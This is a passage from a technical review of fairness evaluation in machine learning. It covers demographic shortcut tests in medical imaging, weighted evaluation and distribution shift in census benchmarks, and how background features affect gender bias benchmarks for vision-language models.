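The strong correlations between encoding and unfairness in Boston come from a different kind of comparison, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with them. Yang and colleagues compared models trained on the same dataset, so the link between a given condition and attribute was the same in every model's training data. The models therefore differed mainly in how much they encoded and used the attribute.

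Brown and colleagues also compared networks trained on different versions of the data, selecting those whose features predicted age with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years so that all encoded age about equally. The 24 networks trained on balanced data had an average unfairness score of 0.0016. The 43 trained on the strengthened data averaged 0.0384, 24 times as high.

A likely explanation is that encoding makes age available to the last layer, while the link between age and illness in the training data determines how much weight that layer gives it. Low encoding can therefore be a useful criterion for choosing among models trained on the same data, as it was for Yang and colleagues, but a poor one for comparing models from different hospitals. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) likewise rejects treating encoding in itself as a fairness violation,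 and suggests Brown and colleagues' method for preventing demographic shortcuts.

The choice of fairness measure also matters. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed the linear traces of age, sex and race from the features of two foundation models and retrained small classifiers on Stanford X-rays. They compared how often the classifiers wrongly called ill patients healthy in each age group. The gap between patients under 40 and the largest age group shrank from 16.7 percentage points to 5.4 with one foundation model, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with the other. AUROC fell by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively.

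Kim and colleagues found no such improvement, but they measured gaps in AUROC, which can stay the same even when error rates at one threshold move closer together. The two studies also used data from different hospitals and removed different attributes. Because Askari and Golnari removed three attributes together, their result does not show how much of the improvement came from age.

### What the test costs and what a null result can show

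Each use of the test requires 125 networks, so the three versions of the fluid data alone took 375. The test also requires the age of every patient, and it works only if scaling the gradient changes the encoding across a wide range. If some subgroups are small, noise in the fairness score can hide a shortcut or suggest one that does not exist.

In a simulation, Brown and colleagues added coloured squares to images of handwritten digits and varied how strongly the colour was linked to the label. The test detected the shortcut in all 50 runs with a strong link. When the link was weak and the network had little need of the colour, the test was positive in three of 50 runs, about the rate expected by chance.

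The null result for acne does not rule out a shortcut as strong as the one in the original X-rays. The acne correlation was −0.177, not far from the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in those X-rays. Its p-value implies that about 100 networks were included in the calculation, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.02. With all 125 networks, the same correlation would have had a p-value just under 0.05. The balanced X-rays provide better evidence against a shortcut, because their interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.30 excludes −0.224.

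Askari and Golnari used a stricter standard when they tested whether strong demographic encoding makes it easier to tell that a patient's images were in the training data. They accepted that two quantities were unrelated only if the whole confidence interval for their correlation lay between −0.1 and 0.1 and a second condition was also met. The shortcut test would need about 400 networks to meet the first condition, even if the observed correlation were zero. But adding networks would not make up for a small test set, because every network is scored on the same patients.

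A positive result indicates that a shortcut is present, but not how much of the unfairness it causes. Other causes may be present too.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a more direct test, which edits an X-ray so that it appears to come from a different camera position and then checks whether a classifier's prediction changes. The test can be run on a single trained classifier without retraining it. It would be harder to apply to age, because an edit that made a patient look older might also add signs of illness.

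In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) argue that comparing outcomes between subgroups can miss a network's reliance on irrelevant features. Their alternative also requires retraining, but it changes the training data instead of the gradient. They trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer in tissue images from several medical centres. One network trained without images from Johns Hopkins misclassified 14% of that centre's squamous-cell cancers. When they added only the centre's images of the other type, adenocarcinoma, to the training data, the error rose to 71%. The network had apparently learned to associate the look of Johns Hopkins images with adenocarcinoma. This shows how readily a network adopts a shortcut when every training image from one centre has the same label, but not how much it would rely on that shortcut with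 the original mix of images.

Software that examines only a network's features takes much less computation, but it can mistake encoding an attribute for using it. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 detection methods and treats information about the attribute as a sign of a shortcut if the label does not account for it. By that standard, a network could be flagged for encoding age even if its last layer ignored it. Three of the 13 methods benchmarked in the paper also reported a shortcut every time in artificial data that contained none. Cajas and colleagues recommend leaving those three out when counting how many methods agree.

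## Census and survey records: when unequal performance is not a sign of a shortcut

The skin model missed acne more often in older patients, yet changing how much age information it encoded made no clear difference to its fairness. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that disaggregated evaluations should be expected to show gaps between subgroups even for the best possible model. Subgroups' data usually differ, and outcomes are harder to predict from some data than from others, so a model that predicts as well as it can for everyone will usually do better in some subgroups.

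The Adult dataset shows how easily accuracy can differ between groups without a shortcut. It contains 48,842 records (*Rectifying Group Irregularities in Explanations for Distribution Shift*, 2023) from the 1994 US census, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compared 1,000 of the men with 1,000 of the women, and found that 291 of the men and 101 of the women earned that much. A rule that predicts nobody earns over $50,000 is therefore correct for about 90% of these women and 71% of these men, a gap of 19 points. The rule cannot be using sex as a shortcut, because it uses no information at all.

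### Four ways subgroups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues distinguish tasks where the inputs lead to the label from tasks where the label leads to the inputs. A person's education and working hours affect their income, whereas an illness causes its symptoms. In each kind of task, subgroups can differ in two basic ways:

- **Covariate shift:** the inputs differ, but their link to the label is the same. More people in one subgroup work part-time, but people with the same hours and education are equally likely to earn over $50,000 in both.
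- **Outcome shift:** the inputs are the same, but their link to the label differs. Both subgroups have the same hours and education, but one earns less because of something the data do not record, such as discrimination by employers.
- **Label shift:** the label is more common in one subgroup, but looks the same in both. Flu is more common among teachers than among office workers, and causes the same symptoms in each.
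- **Presentation shift:** the label is equally common but looks different. Depression affects two age groups equally, but the younger people report sadness and the older people report tiredness.

Label shift corresponds to the differences in prevalence in medical images, and presentation shift to the differences in presentation. Real data rarely fit one type of shift exactly. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) used about 1.6 million census survey records and found that differences between states and years only approximately matched covariate or label shift.

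### What the best possible model guarantees

The best possible model gives each person a score equal to their true chance of having the label, given the model's inputs, which may or may not include the sensitive attribute. Pfohl and colleagues worked out when such a model is guaranteed to meet two fairness standards. Equal calibration, which they call sufficiency, means that people with the same score are equally likely to have the label, whatever their subgroup. Equal error rates, which follow from what they call separation, mean that the equalized odds gap is zero at every threshold.

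| Difference between subgroups | Equal calibration, attribute hidden / seen | Equal error rates, attribute hidden / seen |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes / Yes | No / No |
| Outcome shift | No / Yes | No / No |
| Label shift | No / Yes | Yes / No |
| Presentation shift | No / Yes | No / No |
| Covariate and outcome shift together | No / Yes | No / No |
| Label and presentation shift together | No / Yes | No / No |

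"No" means that the model may fail the standard, not that it must.

Equal calibration follows from the definition of covariate shift. Two people with the same inputs have the same chance of a high income whatever their subgroup, and the best model gives them that chance as their score. About 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 therefore earn over $50,000 in each subgroup. Knowing the subgroup adds no further information, which is why both entries are "yes".

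Error rates are equal under label shift for a different reason. People with flu have the same distribution of symptoms in both subgroups. If the model computes its score from symptoms alone, their scores also have the same distribution, so any threshold flags the same share of them in each subgroup. The same is true of people without flu. This holds even if the model is not a good one, and it explains why model G, which uses only the sign of illness, has the same error rates in subgroups A and B.

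The guarantee no longer holds if the subgroup is also an input to the model. In the original 80/20 benchmark, the best possible scores are then calibrated in both subgroups, but thresholding them at 50% gives the same predictions as model S, which has an equalized odds gap of 100 points.

Pfohl and colleagues mostly assume that the data represent the people on whom the model will be used. If the data do not, the best model for those data can rely on a shortcut. Their result therefore means that a performance gap between groups does not by itself prove that a model uses a shortcut, but a model with a gap may still use one.

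None of the settings guarantees equal average performance across subgroups, whether or not the model sees the attribute. Interpreting a gap requires finding out which difference in the data produced it.

### Weighted evaluation

Weighted evaluation makes two subgroups alike in some respect before comparing the model's performance on them. Suppose a model uses whether people work full-time to predict whether they earn over $50,000. In both subgroups, 60% of full-time workers and 10% of part-time workers earn that much, so the model labels full-time workers as high earners and part-time workers as low earners. Its predictions are correct for 60% of full-time workers and 90% of part-time workers.

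Subgroup A has 800 full-time and 200 part-time workers, and subgroup B has 200 full-time and 800 part-time workers. The model is 66% accurate in A and 84% accurate in B. If we weight each full-time worker in A by 1/4 and each part-time worker in A by 4, A has the same mix of hours as B. The model's accuracy in A then rises to 84%, so the difference in hours explains the whole gap.

Next, suppose that only 40% of full-time workers in B earn over $50,000. The model does not receive the subgroup as an input, and most full-time workers overall still earn more than that, so its predictions stay the same.

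| | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Accuracy in A, weighted to match B | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same link in both subgroups | 66% | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Weaker link in B | 66% | 80% | 84% | 4 points |

In the second case, the model works worse for B once the subgroups have the same mix of hours, because it too often labels B's full-time workers as high earners. In the raw figures, it appears to work better for B.

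The remaining gap depends on which mix of people the comparison uses. Weighting B to match A gives accuracies of 66% and 50%, a gap of 16 points instead of 4. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, weight both groups towards the kinds of people common in both. They use a mix proportional to p(x)q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of people with inputs x in the two groups. Here that gives equal numbers of full-time and part-time workers, and a gap of 10 points.

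Direct weighting from one subgroup to another can also be unstable. If A had only five part-time workers, each would have to stand for 160 people. Pfohl and colleagues avoid this by weighting the whole population to match each subgroup in turn:

1. Choose what to hold equal: the inputs, the label or the model's score.
2. Train a second model to estimate from this variable the chance that a person belongs to the subgroup.
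3. Weight everyone in the population by that chance, which is never more than 1.
4. Measure the original model's performance on the weighted population, and subtract it from the model's actual performance in the subgroup.
5. If a difference remains, beyond what chance would produce, the chosen variable does not fully explain the gap.

The choice in the first step corresponds to a hypothesis about the data. Under covariate shift, holding the inputs equal removes the gap if the model does not see the attribute or is the best possible model. Under label shift, holding the label equal removes the gap if the model does not see the attribute. For example, it removes model H's 18-point gap, which arose only because illness was more common in A. Holding the score equal removes the gap in every setting if the model is the best possible one for each subgroup.

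A model with no remaining gap can still be a bad model. If the working-hours model reversed its predictions, it would be 34% accurate in A and 16% accurate in B in the first case, but weighting would still close the gap completely. Holding the score equal can also miss a pure shortcut. A version of model S that gave everyone in A a score of 80% and everyone in B a score of 20% would pass because it would be perfectly calibrated in each subgroup. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and recommend weighted evaluation in addition to ordinary evaluation.

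### Simulated data and Californian records

Pfohl and colleagues tested their predictions on simulated data, using 50,000 records to train each model and 20,000 to test it. In the label shift data, half of one subgroup and 10% of the other had the label. In the presentation shift data, half of each subgroup had the label, but the single input tended to be higher for people with the label in one subgroup and lower for those in the other.

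The results generally matched the theory. Holding the inputs equal explained the gaps under covariate shift, and holding the label equal explained them under label shift when the model was not given the attribute. Giving the model the attribute generally improved its predictions when the link between inputs and label differed between subgroups, although a higher true-positive rate often came with a higher false-positive rate.

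The one exception was when the subgroup could be predicted almost perfectly from the inputs. Holding the inputs equal then seemed to explain the gap, whatever its cause. In such cases, almost nobody in one subgroup has a counterpart with similar inputs in the other, so the weighted population consists almost entirely of one subgroup, and the method compares that subgroup with itself.

The team then used records of Californians from the American Community Survey, a large US Census Bureau survey. The two tasks were to predict whether a person had an income above $50,000 and whether a person on a low income had public health insurance.

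| Race or ethnicity | Income task: people | Share above $50,000 | Insurance task: people | Share with public insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 151,163 | 44.9% | 104,642 | 28.6% |
| Black | 40,764 | 32.7% | 41,090 | 50.7% |
| Hispanic | 313,007 | 20.0% | 317,534 | 39.3% |
| Multiracial | 23,781 | 37.4% | 20,734 | 32.3% |
| White | 412,572 | 50.4% | 236,842 | 29.9% |
| Other | 8,910 | 30.4% | 8,590 | 39.7% |

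On the income task, the inputs explained more of the performance gaps, and knowing a person's race or ethnicity improved predictions only slightly. On the insurance task, the inputs generally did not explain the gaps, and knowing race or ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every subgroup. People with the same recorded characteristics apparently had different chances of having public insurance depending on their race or ethnicity. So the income task was closer to covariate shift and the insurance task closer to outcome shift, although nobody knows the true causal structure of either dataset.

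Models without race or ethnicity among their inputs were also less well calibrated for some subgroups, though the errors seemed small. On the income task, this affected the "Other" subgroup, which makes up less than 1% of the records. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs did not solve the problem, but training a separate model for each subgroup did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have learned too little about such a small subgroup. That would be a fault in the model, unlike a gap caused only by differences in the data.

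### People missing from the data

Even a careful evaluation can fail if the people in the dataset differ from the people the dataset is supposed to represent. Pfohl and colleagues show that the effects of this selection bias depend on what determines who is included.

If inclusion in the sample depends only on the inputs or the subgroup, the best model that uses both remains correct for the full population. The sample may contain too few part-time workers, but those included have typical incomes for part-time workers in their subgroup. If inclusion depends on the label alone, the scores are wrong, but people with equal scores still have equal chances across subgroups. If it depends on both the label and the subgroup, the scores can be wrong by different amounts in each subgroup.

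One of the simulations had this last pattern. It kept 80% of the people without the label in both subgroups, but only 50% of those with the label in one subgroup and 25% in the other. Suppose that, in both subgroups, half of the people with certain inputs have the label. In the sample, that share falls to 38% in the first subgroup and 24% in the second. A model trained on the sample learns these shares, and they look correct on test data from the same distribution. In the full population, the model underestimates these people's probability of having the label by 12 percentage points in the first subgroup and 26 in the second.

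If high earners were reluctant to answer a survey, and more so in one subgroup, the sample would underrepresent them, especially in that subgroup. Weighting by the recorded inputs would not correct this bias, because it also depends on income, which is the label. An evaluator needs a separate source of information about who is missing.

The sensitive attribute may be missing too. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) reports that most institutions that audit their models lack complete demographic data, sometimes because people in certain groups are less likely to provide it. The missing data affect the size of the measured gaps and the choice of remedy. The paper also warns that reporting results for race and sex separately, without results for each combination of the two, can make levelling down look like a gain in fairness.

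### Adult and newer census benchmarks

Frances Ding and colleagues published Folktables in 2021 as a newer alternative to Adult, based on the American Community Survey. *ShapShift* (2026) uses the five Folktables tasks: predicting income, public health insurance, employment, a recent change of address and a commute of more than 20 minutes. Each task has data from 50 states and Puerto Rico over five years, which gives 255 combinations of place and year, so researchers can train a model on one combination and test it on another.

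When a model is less accurate in one place than in another, the method of Cai and colleagues estimates how much of the gap comes from differences in the inputs and how much from differences in how the inputs relate to the label. In their example, a model that predicts employment is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, but 61% accurate in Maryland. If Maryland has more people of the kinds that were already hard to predict, giving similar West Virginians more weight in training may help. If people with the same characteristics have different chances of having a job in the two states, the model needs new inputs or data from Maryland.

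Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this method in a benchmark called WhyShift. They first examined the subgroups that fairness researchers usually compare. On the Adult dataset, they trained a model on white men, tested it on non-white women, and calculated its relative regret. This is the difference between the model's error rate and that of the best model for non-white women, divided by the best model's error rate. If the first model were wrong 11% of the time and the best one 10%, the relative regret would be 10%.

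The relative regret was small on Adult and on four other common benchmarks. The researchers conclude that the link between inputs and income is largely the same for white men and non-white women. If so, the subgroups in Adult differ mainly by covariate shift, so Adult is a weak test of what happens when that link changes.

However, error rates can miss such changes. Suppose that people with certain inputs have a 45% chance of a high income in one subgroup and a 20% chance in another. Both models label them as low earners, so the relative regret is zero even though the link between inputs and income differs greatly. This may be why the benchmark showed little change between subgroups on the public insurance task, while Pfohl and colleagues, who also examined probabilities, found that race and ethnicity added information on the same task.

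Differences between places were larger. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared 169 pairs of places or years, using census and traffic data. Among the pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, a changed link between the inputs and the outcome accounted for over half of the fall in 87% of cases. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points when a model trained to predict income in California was tested on data from Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency to the inputs reduced that fall to 2.1 points, but it made no significant difference when a model trained on California was tested on South Dakota.

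Adding fairness methods to XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, did not clearly improve on XGBoost alone. Choosing the model with the smallest subgroup gap in California worked about as well as choosing the one with the best average accuracy there. Using some labelled data from Puerto Rico to choose helped considerably more, at least for some kinds of model. A good fairness score on Adult or in one state is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in a place where the same characteristics lead to different incomes.

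### How the subgroup correlation limits fair training

A strong correlation between label and subgroup also limits what fair training can achieve on the original data. Roh and colleagues show that models trained to achieve demographic parity lose more accuracy as the correlation grows, if the overall frequencies of the label and the subgroups stay the same. In theory, equalized odds doesn't require this sacrifice, because a perfectly accurate model satisfies it, but in their simulations the trade-off between accuracy and fairness still worsened as the correlation grew.

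They also prove a limit on satisfying both standards at once. If the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap are both at most ε, then

|difference in prevalence| × |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε,

where TPR and FPR are the model's rates in either subgroup. In the 80/20 example, the left side is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for a model with G's rates, so at least one gap must be 15 points or more. Training can reduce both gaps below that only by making the model worse at telling ill people from well ones. When prevalence is equal, the limit disappears.

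A model trained to be fair under one correlation between group and label can lose accuracy without being fair when that correlation changes. Roh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives each group the same share of positive predictions on biased training data, but loses some accuracy in doing so. On new data where the labels are evenly spread between the groups, the same model is neither accurate nor fair.

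Their remedy is to estimate the new correlation from a small sample, resample the training data to match it, and then apply an existing fair-training method. In one experiment, they trained on Adult and tested on recent census survey data. From a sample of 1,000 new records, they estimated the gap between men and women in the share of high earners at 14.0 percentage points, close to the true 14.7. Resampling before fair training worked better than fair training alone, even though the inputs had also changed.

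On simulated data, resampling helped most when the correlation changed most. When the correlation fell to a tenth of its training value, resampling reduced one method's unfairness score from 0.108 to 0.003. Resampling corrects the number of people in each cell but not changes in how their inputs relate to their labels, which WhyShift found to be the main problem between states.

### A planted feature that reverses

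A more direct way to test for shortcuts is to add one. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026), Liu, Khalil and Goel did this with TabPFN, a model for tabular data that was pre-trained on millions of artificial datasets generated from causal rules. This training might make TabPFN better than other models at ignoring incidental correlations.

The researchers added a meaningless number to each record in four fairness datasets. For people with the positive label, it averaged 1 in the training data and −1 in the test data, while for everyone else it averaged 0 in both. They compared TabPFN with several standard methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs.

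| Dataset | TabPFN: accuracy after reversal | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart (303 patients) | 87% | 68% | 49% |
| Bank (5,000 customers) | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| Law (about 21,000 students) | 21% | 56% | 19% |
| Adult (about 48,000 people) | 75% | 77% | 74% |

TabPFN resisted the planted shortcut well on the heart data and did best on the bank data, but it had no advantage on Adult and collapsed on the law data. Liu, Khalil and Goel attribute the collapse to that dataset's extreme imbalance.

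The figures for Adult and the law data may differ so much because of the balance of their labels, although the models relied on the shortcut in both. The test changed the number only for people with the positive label, and moved it in the direction that training had linked to the negative label. A model that relied on the number would therefore label almost everyone negative, and its accuracy would be close to the share of negatives in the data. In Adult, about three-quarters of people earn $50,000 or less, so even a model that relied entirely on the shortcut would be about 75% accurate. Where nearly everyone has the positive label, such a model would have very low accuracy.

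Judging the models by fairness alone would again have favoured the wrong one. On the heart data, logistic regression was right only 49% of the time, yet its demographic parity gap was 7 points, compared with 25 for TabPFN. Their equalized odds gaps were similar, at 11 and 10 points respectively.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed certain people from the training data, such as 70% of women with long working hours in Adult. TabPFN's accuracy on Adult was 81%, compared with 86% when they removed people at random, and its equalized odds gap was 34 points instead of 29. Other methods did about as badly. But on the bank data, TabPFN's gap was 18 points with the biased sample and 49 with the random one, so the worse data produced the smaller gap. Liu, Khalil and Goel conclude that learning from causal examples helps against planted shortcuts but cannot make up for people who are missing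 from the data.

### Can adjustment explain away injustice?

If women work fewer hours because they cannot find childcare, or hold lower-paid jobs because employers will not promote them, comparing only men and women with the same hours and jobs hides part of the unfairness. In the Adult dataset, *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) found that men and women with the same education had different incomes, and that men and women with a bachelor's degree had different occupations. An evaluation that compared only people with the same education and occupation would treat the difference in occupation as fair.

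Evaluators therefore need a reason for choosing what to hold equal. *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* (2023), an earlier version of the study by Pfohl and colleagues, warns that an unsuitable choice can produce misleading results. *Measuring Model Fairness under Noisy Covariates* (2021) gives a less controversial example, in which a model detects abusive comments about different groups and the evaluator compares only comments on the same topic or in the same language. Even this comparison requires a large dataset that records both the group and the topic.

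Weighted evaluation can be defended on the grounds that the raw accuracy gap does not measure the injustice either. In the working-hours example, the model is more accurate for B, even though B is the subgroup with less full-time work. In Adult, the rule that nobody earns over $50,000 is more accurate for women because a smaller share of them earn that much. The size of the accuracy gap therefore does not show whether women had equal opportunities or whether the model harmed them.

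Weighted evaluation shows only where a difference in performance comes from, which matters because the remedy depends on the source. If working hours explain the whole gap, hiding sex from the model will not close it, though better information about full-time workers might. If a gap remains among people with the same hours, either the model is at fault or its inputs lack something important. Reporting both the raw and weighted gaps keeps the original difference visible.

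This reply does not settle whether anyone should use the model. Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction serves fairness, but note that even accurate models can cause harm and widen disparities. A lender that relied on accurate income predictions would pass on the effects of any discrimination that had lowered those incomes. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) describes audits in which auditors first ask which factors explain a difference in outcomes, then whether those factors are themselves a problem. Weighted evaluation can help with the first question, but the second requires knowing how people came to have different jobs, hours and incomes, which census records do not show.

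## Photographs of men and women: benchmarks that also measure the background

A raw gap in a model's results between photographs of men and women can come from whatever else is in the pictures, just as a raw gap between men and women in census records can come from their working hours. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) tests how much such details affect four widely used gender bias benchmarks.

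These benchmarks assess vision-language models, which process images and text together. Researchers ask a model, for example, whether the person in a photograph is selfish. The photograph doesn't show whether the person is selfish, so researchers compare the model's answers for men and women rather than measure accuracy, and they attribute any difference to gender. If the women appear in kitchens more often than the men, the kitchens may cause part of that difference.

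### Guessing gender without seeing the person

The four benchmarks, COCO-gender, FACET, MIAP and PHASE, consist of real photographs labelled "man" or "woman". Hirota and colleagues excluded photographs showing several people, which left between 4,724 and 28,785 per benchmark. They trained classifiers to guess gender from versions that kept a single feature: a coarse grid of colours, a similar grid of lighting, a list of objects, or the photograph with the person blacked out. Half the people were women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

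| Benchmark | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56.3% | 51.0% | 76.3% | 60.9% |
| FACET | 57.0% | 49.9% | 70.6% | 62.1% |
| MIAP | 57.5% | 51.7% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| PHASE | 68.0% | 60.1% | 81.3% | 66.3% |

Objects were the most predictive feature, at 71% to 81%. The blacked-out photographs still show many of the same objects, but the classifiers trained on these photographs did worse, perhaps because they had only a few thousand training images. The figures are therefore better read as minimum estimates of how predictive each feature is.

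### Two bias scores

For models that answer questions, the bias score is the yes-rate gap (YGap), the share of "yes" answers for men minus the share for women. If a model answers "yes" for 62 of 100 men and 55 of 100 women when asked whether the person can work independently, the gap is +7 points. Hirota and colleagues averaged this gap over 81 questions about personality, skills and occupations. Opposite stereotypes can cancel out in the average. If a model answers "yes" 20 points more often for men on a question about accountants, and 20 points more often for women on a question about teachers, its average gap on those two questions is zero.

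CLIP and similar models score how well a caption fits an image, so people can use them to search a collection of photographs. The bias score for these models, MaxSkew, measures how far the top k results depart from an equal split:

MaxSkew@k = the larger, over men and women, of log(share of the top k results / 0.5).

Suppose a search for "a photo of a doctor", in a collection with equal numbers of men and women, returns 600 photos of men in the top 1,000 results. The score is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. An equal split scores zero, and the score is 0.69 if all the results show the same gender.

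### Altering one feature at a time

Hirota and colleagues then altered the photographs in four ways, each at three strengths. They shifted the hue, changed the brightness, covered 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects with black patches, or blurred everything except the person. In a check on the most strongly altered images, people still recognized the labelled gender at least 99.5% of the time. The researchers avoided image generators because these could have added biases.

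They measured a model's sensitivity to each change as

Δ = 100 × |original score − altered score| / |original score|.

Weak background blurring changed the yes-rate gap of LLaVA-OneVision, a model with about seven billion parameters, by 166% on COCO-gender. Covering 10% of the objects changed that gap by an average of 20.1% across the four benchmarks, and changed the MaxSkew of one CLIP model, ViT-B/32, by 16.6%. Changes in hue usually had a smaller effect.

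Brightness works as a control because it is almost unrelated to gender in three of the benchmarks. Changing it never moved a yes-rate gap by more than 10%. For the retrieval models, it moved MaxSkew by less than 3% on those three benchmarks but by up to 13% on PHASE, the one benchmark where lighting helped predict gender. Features that predicted gender better tended to produce larger shifts, with a correlation of 0.31 for question-answering models and 0.54 for retrieval models.

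The largest retrieval shift was 51%, for ViT-B/32 on PHASE after strong blurring. The model's average MaxSkew rose from 0.18 to 0.26, which corresponds to the more common gender's share of the results rising from about 60% to 65%.

### How much the shifts prove

A percentage change can be large because the original score was small. The scores before and after the change give a different impression:

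| Model and benchmark | Change to the photographs | Yes-rate gap before / after | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, COCO-gender | Weak blur | −1.13 / −3.01 points | 166% |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO-gender | 30% of objects covered | −3.69 / −2.52 points | 32% |
| Qwen2-VL, PHASE | Weak blur | 3.82 / 4.92 points | 29% |
| mPLUG-Owl3, MIAP | Strong blur | 0.02 / −0.64 points | Excluded |

The 166% shift is a change of less than two points. Hirota and colleagues excluded cases where the original gap was under half a point, because Δ becomes unstable there. But in those cases the model looks unbiased, and a user would most want to know whether that result is reliable.

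Small differences also affect the rankings. Qwen2-VL went from the least biased model on FACET to the second most biased when the researchers covered objects. On the original photographs, however, its gap was 0.65 points, only slightly smaller than the next two models' gaps of 0.68 and 0.72.

Δ also omits the direction of the change. Blurring the backgrounds nearly tripled LLaVA-OneVision's gap, when it should have reduced the gap if the backgrounds had created it. Across five retrieval models, four benchmarks and three strengths of each edit, covering objects lowered the average MaxSkew in 59 of 60 cases, while blurring the background raised it in 59 of 60. The objects may therefore have inflated the measured bias while the backgrounds concealed some of it. Blurring may also make a model rely more on the person, the only part of the picture still in focus.

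Models may also respond erratically to the altered photographs because they rarely encounter pictures covered in black patches. The brightness test does not rule this out, because its changes were much milder, at most 30 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A closer control would place black patches of the same size over objects that are equally common in photographs of men and women.

Even a reliable change in the score does not show that the original score was wrong. Hirota and colleagues argue that altering a feature distorts the score when the feature is correlated with gender, and has little effect otherwise. The claim that it otherwise has little effect assumes that the alteration preserves the overall mix of backgrounds, but blurring changes that mix. Suppose men and women appear in kitchens equally often, and a model treats them differently only when it recognizes a kitchen. Blurring the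 backgrounds would then remove the measured gap, even though that gap reflected a real difference in treatment.

The experiments show that the scores depend on more than the person in the photograph. They are weaker evidence that the benchmarks overstate bias, since many of the changes increased the measured bias.

### Reporting sensitivity beside the score

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of spurious features. Nobody can label and balance every colour and background, and removing everything connected with gender could also remove useful information. They recommend reporting each bias score with the model's average Δ. In their example, a model with a yes-rate gap of 0.05 and a Δ of 10% is more reliably unbiased than one with a gap of 0.03 and a Δ of 50%.

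They also suggest combining the two numbers as bias × (1 + αΔ), where α is the weight given to stability. With α = 1, the two models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the unstable model gets the better score. The ranking matches their verdict only when α is above 2. A model with an original gap of zero would also get a perfect score, however unstable it was. Reporting the gap before and after each change, in points and with its sign, would avoid both problems.

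### Is a reaction to kitchens part of gender bias?

Suppose a model is asked whether the person in each photograph would be better suited to be a cook, and half of the women but only a tenth of the men are shown in kitchens.

| | In a kitchen | Elsewhere | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" for women | 70% | 20% | 45% |
| "Yes" for men | 50% | 20% | 23% |

The total effect of gender is the 22-point difference, which includes how both the person and the places where men and women appear affect the model's output. The controlled direct effect is the difference that remains when the background stays the same. It is 20 points if everyone is in a kitchen and zero if everyone is elsewhere.

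A natural direct effect compares men and women using the backgrounds that one group actually has. If the men appeared in kitchens as often as the women, the model would output "yes" for 35% of them, so the direct effect would be 10 points and the backgrounds would account for the other 12. With the men's backgrounds, the direct effect is 2 points and the backgrounds account for the other 20. As with weighted evaluation of census records, the result depends on which group's circumstances the comparison uses.

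The direct effect measures whether the model would have responded differently if the same photograph had shown a man. An engineer needs to know this to decide what to fix. The total effect measures whether women receive different results from men, given the photographs that exist of each. Someone deciding whether to use the model needs this figure, calculated from the photographs the model will process. A benchmark with an unusual number of kitchen photographs gives the wrong total effect even if it measures the model's responses perfectly.

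Hirota and colleagues treat only the direct effect as true gender bias. That is reasonable when the background is legitimate evidence, since a person standing in a restaurant kitchen is more likely to be a cook. It is less convincing when the question is whether someone is selfish, because a kitchen is no evidence of that. If the model's answer depends on the kitchen anyway, the error affects women more often, and it harms them as much as an error based on their faces would.

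In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) make a more fundamental objection. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants were admitted. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to competitive ones. The computer scientist Judea Pearl treats choice of department as an effect of sex, and equates intentional discrimination with the direct effect of sex that remains when department is held constant.

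Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a bodily trait that exists first and then causes social patterns. They argue that the patterns are part of what makes sex a social category, much as belief in the resurrection is part of being Catholic rather than an effect of it. Finding a Catholic who rejects a doctrine does not reveal the effect of Catholicism without its doctrines. On this view, the association between women and kitchens is part of what gender means in society, so subtracting it removes some of what a study of gender bias should examine.

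Researchers can still change a face in a photograph and record a model's response, but this experiment measures the effect of particular visible cues in particular settings, not of gender in general.

Showing men and women in every setting provides evidence for both sides of the dispute. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) includes a test that places photo cutouts of men and women against both kitchens and construction sites, and scores models by worst-group accuracy, as in Waterbirds. A bias benchmark built this way would measure all four "yes" rates in the cook example. Researchers could then calculate the direct effect in each setting and the total effect for any mix of settings.

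### Matched faces

Another approach is to generate faces that differ in only a few chosen respects. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used such faces to re-examine a well-known finding that commercial systems misclassified dark-skinned women's gender far more often than other people's. The earlier test used photographs of members of parliament, among whom almost no light-skinned women had short hair, so skin colour was correlated with hair length.

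The team's method has four steps:

1. Generate 5,000 faces and have people rate features such as skin colour, hair length, age and apparent gender.
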